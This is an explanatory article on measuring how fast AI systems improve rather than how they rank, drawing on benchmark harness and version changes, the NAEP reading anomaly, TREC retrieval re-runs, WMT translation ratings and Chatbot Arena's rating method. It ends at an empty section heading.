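# Measuring how fast AI systems improve, not only how they rank

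## Rank, score, rate of improvement and acceleration

An evaluation series is a test of AI systems that one organiser repeats over time. Each repetition, called a round, tests the systems that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer at the time. The organiser usually publishes the results as a ranking, with the best system first. A ranking helps a buyer choose a system, but because it describes a single moment, it is much less useful for judging whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to, or whether one developer is improving faster than its rivals.

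Four quantities are easy to confuse. A system's score is its result on the test, such as the percentage of tasks it solved. Its rank is its place among the systems tested in the same round. A developer's rate of improvement is the change in its score per unit of time, measured on the same scale. Acceleration is an increase in that rate. The table shows three invented developers that took the same test twice, a year apart.

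| Developer | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Rank, round 1 | Rank, round 2 | Rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 82% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 60% | 75% | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 70% | 71% | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The round 2 results show that A leads and B is seven points behind, but not that B gained more than seven times as much as A over the year. Comparing the two rankings helps a little, since B rises from third to second, but B would have risen just as far with a score of 72%. C drops a place even though its score improved.

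The frontier, meaning the best score any system has reached by a given date, does not show B's improvement either. It moves from 80% to 82%, because A has the best score in both rounds. A chart of the frontier would show slow progress in a year when one developer's system improved a great deal.

Now suppose that all three systems had gained 10 points. Their scores would be 90%, 70% and 80%, and the ranking would be the same as in round 1, just as it would if none of them had improved. Ranks don't reflect a change that every system shares, so they can't be used to detect a general speed-up in AI.

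Measuring acceleration takes at least three rounds, because each rate is calculated from two. If B reached 85% in a third round a year later, its rate would have dropped from 15 points a year to 10, so it would be improving more slowly than before, though still quickly. If C went from 71% to 78%, its rate would have risen from 1 point a year to 7, so it would have accelerated while staying in last place.

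Chance also has a larger effect on the later quantities in this list. If the test has 100 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 4 points, from √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100). The change between two such scores, on separately drawn tasks, has a standard error of √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points, so the gains of A and C could easily be luck, while B's probably is not. Acceleration combines three scores, as third − 2 × second + first, so its standard error is √6 × 4, or nearly 10 points. Reusing the same tasks reduces these errors, because a lucky or unlucky choice of tasks then affects every round alike. Even so, scores precise enough to rank systems can be far too noisy to reveal a change of pace. A breakthrough here means a jump above the earlier trend that is too large for noise or a change in the test to explain, so identifying one requires both an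 earlier trend and some estimate of the noise.

### Points or log-odds

All of this arithmetic treats a one-point difference in score as the same difference in the thing measured, wherever it falls on the scale. A scale with this property, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, is called an interval scale. The percentage of tasks solved may or may not be an interval scale.

If one system's success rate rises from 90% to 95% and another's rises from 50% to 60%, the second gains twice as many percentage points. But the first halves its failures, from 10 in a hundred to 5, while the second cuts its failures by only a fifth, from 50 to 40. Log-odds take this reduction in failures into account. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

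| | Odds before | Odds after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 9 | 19 | 2.197 | 2.944 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.405 | 10 | 0.41 |

The second system improved faster when measured in points, but the first improved faster when measured in log-odds, even though the data are the same. Rescaling scores without changing their order doesn't affect the systems' ranks, but it can change which system has the higher rate of improvement or acceleration.

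Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many large school tests, provides a serious argument for log-odds. In its simplest model, the log-odds of solving a task equal the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty. If the difficulty stays fixed, a given gain in log-odds is the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale. But the model assumes that ability works this way, and real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the log-odds of an overall percentage only approximate ability. There is also a case for plain percentage points. A firm that gives a system a hundred jobs gets ten more finished when the success rate rises from 50% to 60%, but only five more when it rises from 90% to 95%.

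Before it came up in AI, the statistician Henry Braun raised this problem about the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the recurring US test of school pupils. He argued that the results of such surveys are already hard to interpret, and even harder when the scales are "not uniquely determined". Researchers now dispute in print whether indexes that combine many AI tests have a meaningful scale at all.

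Computing the gains on both scales is an easy precaution. For the three invented developers, the log-odds gains are 0.13 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.05 for C. B comes first on either scale, so the finding that B improved fastest does not depend on which one is used. Where the scales disagree, anyone who claims that one developer improved faster than another has to justify the choice of scale.

Neither percentage scores nor log-odds measure improvement well near a test's ceiling, where better systems can no longer score much higher. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this problem in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, followed by GPT-4 with 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o with 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2% in 2025. The rates of improvement between these scores suggest that progress nearly stopped after GPT-4.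 Lee attributes this to errors in about 6.5% of the questions, which mean that a system answering correctly could score only around 93%. Converting the scores to log-odds would not fix the problem, because log-odds are calculated with 100% as the maximum.

### What has to stay the same between rounds

A rate is a difference between two scores divided by the time between them. Anything other than the system that changes the scores, or the dates, ends up in the rate as well. Six things need to stay constant:

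- The test items, or at least their difficulty. On harder items a better system can score lower than its predecessor did.
- The scale. Some tests report ratings relative to a reference system or group, and the numbers shift when the reference does. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, set human experts at 1000 on one of its work tests in June 2026, and by the end of September had tied the same test to a DeepSeek model at 1600.
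- The scoring rule, including whoever or whatever marks the answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) brought in a new AI grader for three tests in August and updated a fourth test, most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, but one of Meta's gained 2.7.
- The harness and the budget. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, its prompts and its handling of memory. The budget is how much computing, time or money the system may use.
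- The rule of entry. If one round admits only released models and the next admits unreleased ones, a developer's score jumps by however many months of work it had in reserve.
- The date assigned to a system. Ten points gained between releases six months apart make 20 points a year. Date the second system by a test that took place three months after its release, and the same ten points make about 13.

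Two cases from September 2026 show how large these effects can be. Both involve GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month.

A model's score can depend on the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a system has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline results for the model. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, where the model also keeps its internal reasoning between requests and the software condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

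The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, since Astra ran at maximum for the first and two settings lower, at "high", for the second. The gap remains at equal effort. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the adapter at maximum effort, 54.8% and 99.9% at high, and 35.2% and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Equal effort settings need not mean equal spending. On the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning effort cost nearly $50,000. An organiser who promises a constant budget therefore has to specify its unit, such as dollars or reasoning effort.

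The difference in harnesses matters mainly because people compared scores across them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the same two numbers in one row, with a footnote on Astra's harness. The mixed comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

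Sol also does better under the friendlier conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how retained reasoning and condensed conversations affected its scores. So part of the 92 points was already available to the older model. A gain of 55 points from one model to the next is still very large, and ARC Prize calls Astra a step change based on its results. The mismatch of harnesses exaggerated a real gain, but if that gain had been smaller, the mismatch could have created the appearance of a breakthrough by itself. ARC Prize now reports labelled results for both harnesses, which amounts to running two series side by side.

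The second case concerns the test items. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on about ten tests, and the company replaces tests as models outgrow them. OpenAI's launch page gave scores on version 4.1.1 of the index. A few days later Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3. These are the same models on both:

| Model | Developer | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
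|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 within days, although Astra had not become worse. Joining the index's published top scores into one line would make AI appear to be in decline. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the best models scored 73 on the version before 4.0 and 50 on version 4.0, released in January 2026. The top score had risen to 63 by August and was 53 in September.

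The models' scores did not all fall by the same amount, as the last column shows, and this is a more serious problem than the overall fall, which is easy to spot. OpenAI's progress from Sol to Astra is 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 and 6 points on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at 4 points on version 4.2, which lasted only a few days. So OpenAI's measured rate of improvement differs by a factor of about twenty depending on the version. Much of the difference comes from a few tests. Version 4.3 added a harder set of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. That test carries a tenth of the weight, so it alone accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points. Astra's rank also changed, from fourth of these five models on version 4.1.1 to level with the leader on version 4.3.

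Artificial Analysis has a good reason for the changes. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, because the best models had saturated it and it would have hidden further progress, as MMLU did. The company also says it had held back updates for months to keep the index stable through several big launches. It then went through four versions in September. It moves current models to each new version, so comparisons within a version remain fair, provided that both models ran with similar effort. Effort can change a score considerably, as Artificial Analysis has since listed Astra at 57 with maximum effort and 43 with low effort.

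### Anchors, linking and the fall in reading scores that did not happen

When a test has to change, the standard way to keep measuring a trend is to include some of the same systems or test items in several rounds. These are called anchors. Linking uses the shared anchors to put scores from different tests on one scale.

A small example shows the method. Suppose two old systems take both an old test and a new, harder one. The first scores 70 on the old test and 50 on the new. The second scores 60 and 30. A gap of 20 on the new test therefore corresponds to a gap of 10 on the old, and a straight line through the two anchors gives

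old score = 45 + 0.5 × new score.

A new system that has taken only the new test and scored 65 gets 45 + 32.5 = 77.5 on the old scale. A single anchor would have shown how far the level shifted but not how much the scale stretched. With three or more anchors, the organiser can also check whether they lie on one line.

The Artificial Analysis figures fail that check. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 53 on version 4.3 but are 4.5 points apart on version 4.1.1, so no formula that converts a version 4.3 score into a version 4.1.1 score can be right for both. The two versions give weight to different skills. Linking works to the extent that both tests measure the same thing, and running the same systems on both doesn't change what the tests measure.

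Anchors can also fail when the items stay the same but the conditions around them change, as school testers had to learn. NAEP tests samples of American pupils at ages 9, 13 and 17, and its reading trend goes back to 1971. In 1987, staff compiling the 1986 reading results found that scores had fallen sharply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. NAEP's executive director called the drop "a real mystery". Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that it was apparently unprecedented in the assessment's 18 years and that the investigation had already delayed publication by at least four months.

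The fall looked suspicious from the start. Two years is a short time for the reading of a whole country's children to get much worse. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) also noted that the 13-year-olds seemed to have improved slightly. A real decline among both younger and older pupils, but not 13-year-olds, would need an unusual cause.

The test, however, had changed a good deal. Messick (1985) had listed the changes in advance in *The 1986 NAEP Design*. NAEP redefined its age groups, moved from testing at three points in the school year to a single period in spring, and covered four subjects, including mathematics and science. The reading questions also appeared in a different order and alongside different questions, a problem Zwick (1991) later examined in *Effects of Item Order and Context on Estimation of NAEP Reading Proficiency*. Many questions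 were the same in both years, and NAEP used them as anchors. But an anchor question's difficulty can change even when its wording doesn't, because a pupil who reaches a passage late in a booklet, tired and short of time, may do worse on it than one who reaches it first.

The observed fall was thus the sum of two unknowns:

observed change = real change in pupils + effect of the new test conditions.

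The 1984 and 1986 scores alone could not show how much of the fall reflected a real change in pupils' reading and how much came from the new test conditions. Albert Beaton, Rebecca Zwick and their colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which ran NAEP, used an experiment in the 1988 round to separate the two. One random sample of pupils took the 1984 version of the reading test and another took the 1986 version. Both groups came from the same population in the same year, so any difference between their averages, beyond sampling error, had to come from the test. Subtracting that difference from the fall seen in 1986 leaves an estimate of the real change. This assumes that the new conditions had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988, which seems reasonable over two years but would be less so over ten.

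Most of the fall in the 1986 reading results disappeared. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported the conclusion that the change in test design was the most likely cause, and that pupils' reading had not dropped significantly. NAEP again left the 1986 results out of its trend report. The full study, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), gave testing specialists a maxim that measuring change requires keeping the measure the same.

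Taken literally, the rule is too strict, especially for AI, where a test left unchanged for two years is often at its ceiling. The 1988 experiment suggests a workable version. An organiser who must change a test can run the old and new versions side by side for at least one round, to measure how the change affects scores before anyone reads a trend across it. It is better to do this at the time of the change than afterwards, as NAEP did, which left it without a usable reading result for 1986.

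During the investigation, Education Week (1988) reported a complaint that an assessment does little good if people respond to every surprise by looking for other explanations. People will have the same doubt about a sudden rise in AI scores whenever the harness or the items changed in that round. Even if the rise reflects a real breakthrough, the organiser will have no way to show it.

NAEP has two reading series. One kept the old scale and allowed direct comparison from 1971 to 2012. The other has its own scale and a trend that begins in 1992. The two trend lines do not quite match where they overlap in time, even though both describe the reading of American schoolchildren.

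## Text retrieval: running old systems on every year's test

A software system from several years ago can take this year's test if it still runs, whereas NAEP could not give its 1986 test to the pupils of 1984. In the 1990s, researchers at Cornell University and a small company, SabIR Research, ran old versions of their search system, SMART, on new tests. They could then tell how much of the change in its score came from the system and how much from the test.

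The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a test of retrieval systems, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), every year since 1992. Twenty-five research groups entered the first round, and 56 entered the seventh, in 1998. In the main task of those years, NIST gave every group the same document collection (about two gigabytes of text in the first round) and 50 new topics. A topic describes what somebody wants to find, such as documents on hydrogen energy. For each topic, a system returned a ranked list of documents. NIST then pooled the top documents from the groups' lists, and its assessors read them to decide which were relevant.

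The main score, mean average precision, is higher the closer the relevant documents are to the top of the list. Precision is the share of the documents retrieved so far that are relevant. The calculation takes the precision at each relevant document's place in the list and averages these values. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, fourth and tenth, then

average precision = (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.6.

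A relevant document that the system misses adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. The system's overall score is the mean of its scores on all topics, so with two topics, a system that scores 0.6 on one and 0.2 on the other gets 0.4.

### Seven versions of SMART on seven tests

Scores from different years were not comparable, because NIST changed the topics every year and often the documents too. Chris Buckley, Mandar Mitra, Janet Walz and Claire Cardie, of the SMART team, explained the problem in the proceedings of the 1998 round, *The Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)* (Voorhees and Harman, 1999). Topics in the first two rounds came with a list of useful search terms, which NIST dropped in 1994. NIST cut much more of the topic text in 1995 and kept topics short from then on. The average number of relevant documents per topic fell from 328 in 1992 to a little over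 90 in 1997 and 1998, as NIST stopped using very broad topics, which were easy.

The team therefore ran the SMART methods from each of the seven rounds on the tests from all seven. The 1992 version matched the words of a topic against those of each document, giving more weight to words that were frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. By 1994 SMART also expanded the query. It treated the top documents from a first search as relevant, added words from them to the query and searched again. The 1995 version corrected better for document length. The 1996 version re-ranked the top 50 documents before choosing the extra words, and the 1997 version also grouped the top documents into clusters. The 1998 version was almost identical to the 1997 one.

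The table gives the mean average precision of four versions. The last row compares the 1998 version with the original one from 1992.

| SMART version | 1992 test | 1993 test | 1994 test | 1995 test | 1996 test | 1997 test | 1998 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.340 | 0.351 | 0.322 | 0.212 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.168 |
| 1996 | 0.376 | 0.383 | 0.399 | 0.313 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.255 |
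| 1997 | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.401 | 0.307 | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.251 |
| 1998 | 0.378 | 0.384 | 0.400 | 0.314 | 0.212 | 0.180 | 0.254 |
| Gain, 1992 to 1998 | +55% | +47% | +91% | +105% | +102% | +89% | +124% |

Each column shows different versions on the same test, so a rise from top to bottom means SMART improved. Each row shows one version on different tests, so changes in its score reflect how hard the tests were. For example, the 1998 version scores 0.400 on the 1994 test but only 0.180 on the 1997 test.

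The 1997 version of SMART beats the 1994 version on all seven tests, but anyone who followed the yearly rounds would have seen only the current version's score on the current test. Those scores fell from 0.322 in 1994 to 0.205 in 1996 and 0.177 in 1997, then rose to 0.254 in 1998. Almost none of that 44% rise came from changes to SMART, since the 1997 version scores 0.251 on the 1998 test. *The TREC-8 Tasks* describes a three-year effort by NIST to build a single collection with 150 topics. As part of that effort, NIST kept nearly the same documents for the 1997 and 1998 rounds, so fifty new topics were enough to change the difficulty that much.

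SMART's yearly scores rose by about 4%, from 0.244 in 1992 to 0.254 in 1998. On a fixed test, its score rose by between 47% and 124%, so it is fair to say that it roughly doubled. A more exact figure depends on the test and on whether the gain is measured in percent or in points. The percentage gain on the 1998 test is more than twice that on the 1992 test, but in points the two gains are nearly equal, at about 0.14 and 0.13.

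The slowdown depends much less on these choices. From 1994 to 1996, SMART's score rose by between 9% and 59%, depending on the test. From 1996 to 1998, it changed by between −2% and +3%. Differences that small mean little with 50 topics, because results vary so much from topic to topic. In 1998 the team entered one run that used only the topics' titles and another that used their full text. The full-text run had the better average, 0.267 against 0.233, but the title-only run did better on 19 of the 50 topics.

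Other TREC systems levelled off at about the same time, partly because research groups moved on to newer tasks such as web search. The untried techniques also helped on some topics and hurt on others, so the average stayed the same. In 2003 NIST brought together 28people to compare seven search systems in detail, and they concluded that existing techniques should improve results considerably on well over half of the topics they studied. The systems had therefore probably not reached the test's ceiling. The difficulty was telling in advance which technique suited which topic.

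The team knew the answers to earlier tests when it developed later versions, so the 1998 version may score a little too high on the tests of 1992 to 1997. The 1998 test is a good check, because nobody could have tuned any version to its topics. On that test, the versions from 1994 to 1998 score 0.168, 0.226, 0.255, 0.251 and 0.254. The early gains are still large and the plateau is just as clear.

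SMART's older versions were designed for long topics, so the short topics of later rounds put them at a disadvantage. Some of the 124% gain on the 1998 test may therefore come from adapting to short topics. The 55% gain on the 1992 test is a more cautious estimate of how much SMART improved at its original task.

Pooling can make progress look too small. NIST's assessors read only the documents that entrants in that round had ranked highly, and the scoring treats all others as irrelevant. If a later system finds a relevant document that nobody found in 1992, its score on the 1992 test doesn't go up. The team also saved time by running its old methods with its current indexing and weighting software, so the gains leave out any improvement in that software. A strict experiment would have needed seven complete, working old systems.

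### Published gains that did not add up

The grid ends in 1998, but researchers kept reporting improvements in search for another decade, often using TREC's old collections. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) checked whether these gains accumulated. They reviewed the papers from two leading conferences, SIGIR (1998 to 2008) and CIKM (2004 to 2008), that reported results on four families of TREC collections. These papers claimed improvements in dozens of experiments, and the improvements were often statistically significant.

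A paper of this kind typically compares the score of a new method with that of a baseline, an existing method that the researchers run themselves. Armstrong and colleagues compared both scores with those NIST keeps on file for the systems that entered the original TREC round. The baselines were often worse than the median original entrant. Only a handful of the improved systems beat the best automatic entrant, even though some of the original entries were ten years old. Armstrong and colleagues found "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved during the past decade".

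An invented example shows how papers can keep reporting gains without improving on the best existing system. Suppose the best system in the original round scored 0.33. One paper later raises a baseline from 0.23 to 0.26, and another raises a different baseline from 0.24 to 0.27. Each reports a gain of about 13%. The best score is still 0.33, and neither paper has come close to it, but a reader who multiplies the two gains might conclude that search has improved by 27%. Combining the two methods might not help much either, because both may fix the same failures, which a stronger system has already fixed another way. Later experiments found that gains of this kind add up in some cases and not in others.

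In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues concluded that a significant gain over a baseline is not enough, because it also matters how good the baseline was. They also set up an online database of past results so that researchers could routinely compare a new method with the best earlier score.

In a companion study, *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) ran five publicly available search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. Unlike in the SMART experiment, the fixed systems were modern, and their scores were used to gauge the difficulty of each test. If TREC's entrants had been improving, their scores should have risen relative to those of the fixed systems, but neither the median entrant's scores nor the top entrants' scores did.

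This seems to contradict the SMART table, where scores rose a good deal between 1994 and 1996. SMART was most likely catching up with better systems. At the 1994 round, a group at City University in London had already presented BM25, a formula for weighting words that researchers still use as a baseline. SMART's scores alone can't show whether the best systems also improved. The negative finding covers only ranking by the text of documents, without records of what users click on, so it leaves out much of what commercial search engines were doing in those years.

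### Neural networks and the same doubt again

In the 2010s researchers began to rank documents with neural networks and again reported large gains. Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo suspected that, as before, they were comparing against weak baselines. In 2018 he pointed to two recent papers whose improved scores were no better than those of a well-tuned older method with query expansion. The following year Wei Yang, Lin and two colleagues tested this more thoroughly by gathering published results on a TREC collection from 2004, which includes the 150 topics of 1997 to 1999. They found no upward trend. The best result was about ten years old, and no recent neural method came close to it.

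They also added five neural methods to a strong older baseline, and one produced a significant improvement, so the doubt was justified for most of the methods they tried but not for all neural ranking. Lin withdrew his general scepticism at the end of 2019, after ranking methods built on BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, showed clear gains over strong baselines. Because the collection and the baselines had stayed the same, researchers could see that the long plateau had ended.

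TREC's later rounds are harder to interpret. In 2019 it started a track (its term for a separate task) for neural methods trained on hundreds of thousands of queries. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the best neural methods led traditional ones by more than in earlier rounds, and says the larger gap could be due to progress in the field or to a change in how the organisers sampled the queries.

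Traditional methods hardly change from year to year, so they serve as a baseline. But a growing lead over an old system is weak evidence of progress, because the size of the lead also depends on the test. In the SMART table, the 1998 version's lead over the 1992 version ranges from 47% to 124% across tests, although both versions are fixed. To establish whether systems improved in 2022, the organisers would have had to run the best neural systems of 2021 on the 2022 queries. The overview expresses more confidence than in earlier years that outsiders can reuse its test collection, meaning that it gives fair scores to systems that did not take part. This makes it possible to run the check later on any system that somebody has kept.

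### What it would take with AI models

The hard part of re-testing old commercial AI models is keeping access to them. A developer usually offers a model over the internet and withdraws it after a year or two, and then nobody outside the company can run it on a new test. The SMART team owned its system, so it could re-run old methods at any time.

Developers therefore first need to keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and let the organiser of a test use them after the model has left the market. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preserving weights does not by itself give outside testers access. Anyone can store an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, so such models are the safest choice for long-term comparisons. However, testing them doesn't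 measure how fast the developers of closed models are improving.

The organiser also has to decide what counts as the old system. To measure how much the change of model contributed, the organiser can run the old model in a current harness, much as the SMART team ran old methods with new indexing software. Measuring the improvement in the whole product also requires the old harness, but some of its tools can't be stored. Live web search, for example, returns different pages in 2026 than it did in 2024.

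SMART was cheap to run. It answered simple searches in well under a second on a machine that cost less than $10,000. Running seven models on seven tests takes 49 runs, which would cost nearly $1.3 million if each cost $26,000, as GPT-6 Astra's best Standard run on ARC-AGI-3 did. Most of these runs are unnecessary. Results from new models on old tests are also less trustworthy than results from old models on new tests, because the questions and answers may be in the new models' training data.

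It would be enough to run one or two older models from each developer on every new test. The models should be recent enough not to score close to zero, since a score of zero doesn't show how far behind a model is. This is easiest before the old model is withdrawn, so an organiser who knows the withdrawal date can schedule the new test ahead of it. Saving the old model's answers helps only if the grader changes, because a new grader can mark them again but new questions need a model that still runs.

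## Machine translation and Chatbot Arena: rankings by human preference

A TREC assessor judges whether a document is relevant to a topic, and that judgment doesn't depend on how well other systems searched. In tests of translation systems and chatbots, people often judge instead which of several outputs is better. Their judgments rank the systems but, like any ranking, don't show an improvement that all the systems share.

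WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, holds a translation contest every year. From 2007, its judges saw a sentence, a human translation of it and the outputs of five competing systems, and ranked the five from best to worst. Each judge's ranking contains ten pairwise comparisons, which the organisers used to rank the systems overall.

A system's share of wins therefore depended on which other systems entered. Suppose a system wins 60% of its comparisons one year. A year later it translates much better, but so do its rivals. It may still win 60%, or only 50% if the weakest entrants have dropped out. A win also counted the same whether the better translation was slightly smoother than the other or the only one that made sense.

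### Rating one translation at a time

*Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin, Moffat and Zobel, 2014) replaced these comparisons with ratings of single translations. Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel had also worked on the retrieval studies by Armstrong and colleagues. The 2014 paper compared the best system from WMT's 2007 round with the best from 2012 for seven language pairs: German, French and Spanish to and from English, and Czech to English.

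The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They rated one machine translation at a time by marking a point on an unnumbered line, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100. For fluency, judges marked how strongly they agreed that the text was fluent in the target language. For adequacy, they marked how well the text expressed the meaning of a human translation shown on the same screen. Judges didn't see the original sentence, so they needed to know only the target language.

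Ratings from anonymous online workers are useful only if the workers pay attention, so the researchers included ten damaged translations in each job of 100, with the undamaged versions elsewhere in the job. To test fluency judges, they inserted copies of two words at random places. To test adequacy judges, they cut out a run of words, such as four from a sentence of 9 to 15. They kept a judge's ratings only if the judge scored the damaged versions significantly lower. Of 557 fluency judges, 321 passed, as did 283 of 542 adequacy judges. The jobs also contained exact repeats, which the researchers didn't use to select judges. Among those who passed, 314 fluency judges and 282 adequacy judges gave the repeats about the same average score as the first time.

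Careful judges can still differ in how strict they are and how much of the scale they use. To correct for this, the researchers also calculated standardised scores:

standardised score = (rating − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation.

A rating of 60 from a judge whose ratings average 40 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes +1. So does a rating of 80 from a judge whose ratings average 70 with a standard deviation of 10.

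The sentences in the 2012 test were different from those of 2007, and possibly harder. The researchers therefore had one current system translate both tests, to serve as an anchor, and added the difference between its scores:

gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (anchor on 2007 test − anchor on 2012 test).

On average over the seven language pairs, this gives

fluency: (58.0 − 53.5) + (64.1 − 58.2) = 10.4 points

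adequacy: (56.0 − 54.0) + (65.0 − 56.7) = 10.3 points.

On the standardised scale the gains are 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations. They vary a great deal between languages:

| Language pair | Fluency gain | Adequacy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| English to Spanish | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| French to English | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| German to English | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| Spanish to English | 9.2 | 7.8 |
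| English to French | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| English to German | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Czech started from a low level, with a fluency score of 40.8 in 2007 against 56.7 for Spanish to English.

The anchor accounts for 8.3 of the 10.3 points of measured improvement in adequacy. For Spanish to English, the best system of 2012 scored 3.3 points lower for adequacy than the best of 2007, and the correction turns this into a gain of 7.8. The result therefore depends heavily on one system having no special advantage on the older test. It might have had one, since a system built after 2012 could have learned from texts of 2007 or from the test itself. The 2007 test would then look too easy, and the gain would be too large. Running the best system of 2007 on the 2012 test as well, as the SMART team did with its old versions, would have provided a check.

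With only two dates, the study can give an average rate of improvement, about 2 points a year, but can't show whether that rate changed. Unlike with scores from old rounds, a change in people's standards between 2007 and 2012 could not affect the comparison, because the same judges rated translations from both years, mixed together.

WMT later made ratings out of 100 its main method too. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services that the organisers added. Professional annotators judged translations for about half of the 30 language pairs, mostly using Error Span Annotation, in which they mark the faulty passages in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. For two language pairs they used a more detailed scheme, in which the score is based on the type and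 severity of each error.

These scores no longer depend directly on which other systems entered, but they are not comparable from year to year. In 2025 the organisers picked harder texts because the old ones had become too easy. WMT could measure progress between years by adding a few systems from the previous round to each new round, or by having annotators rate old and new translations together.

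### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has collected comparisons from the public since spring 2023. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or choose "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply one grading standard. By January 2024 they had around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users.

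The site converts votes into ratings like those of chess players. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post in which the research group behind the site introduced its method, uses the Elo formula from chess. If models i and j have ratings Ri and Rj, the probability that i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400)).

A model with a 50-point lead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)) ≈ 57% of the votes. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and one of 400 points to 91%. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the ratings form an interval scale in the log-odds.

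The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any predictions. Chiang and colleagues set one model's value to zero. Arena adds 1,000 to its results to put them in the range of chess ratings, and calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic". A rating of 1,300 has no meaning by itself, and it represents an improvement on an earlier model's 1,200 only if votes connect the two models.

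Suppose model A has a rating of 1,200. A year later, model B wins 57% of its votes against A, so its rating is 1,250. A then leaves the site, and the following year model C wins 57% of its votes against B and gets 1,300. The formula implies that C would beat A 64% of the time, even though the two never met, because both were compared with B. If A, B and all the other old models had left before C arrived, no votes would connect C's rating to A's. C could be listed at 1,300 or at 900, and either rating would fit the votes equally well.

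The connection is stronger when many old models stay, since an error in B's rating would otherwise carry over to every later model. It also depends on each model's strength staying the same. Chess organisations update a player's rating after each game, which gives recent games more weight, because players get better or worse. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so in December 2023 LMSYS (2023) switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula but finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, regardless of their order. Ratings from different editions of the leaderboard can still differ for reasons unrelated to the models, so a developer's rate of improvement should come from two ratings in the same edition.

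LMSYS soon found a case where the connection was weak. It had counted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 as one model. When it rated them separately, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, so GPT-4 seemed to have become worse. But the March version had left the site in June and had never faced the models that arrived later. The users or their questions might also have changed. LMSYS put the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and the March version still did well.

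### Voters who expect more

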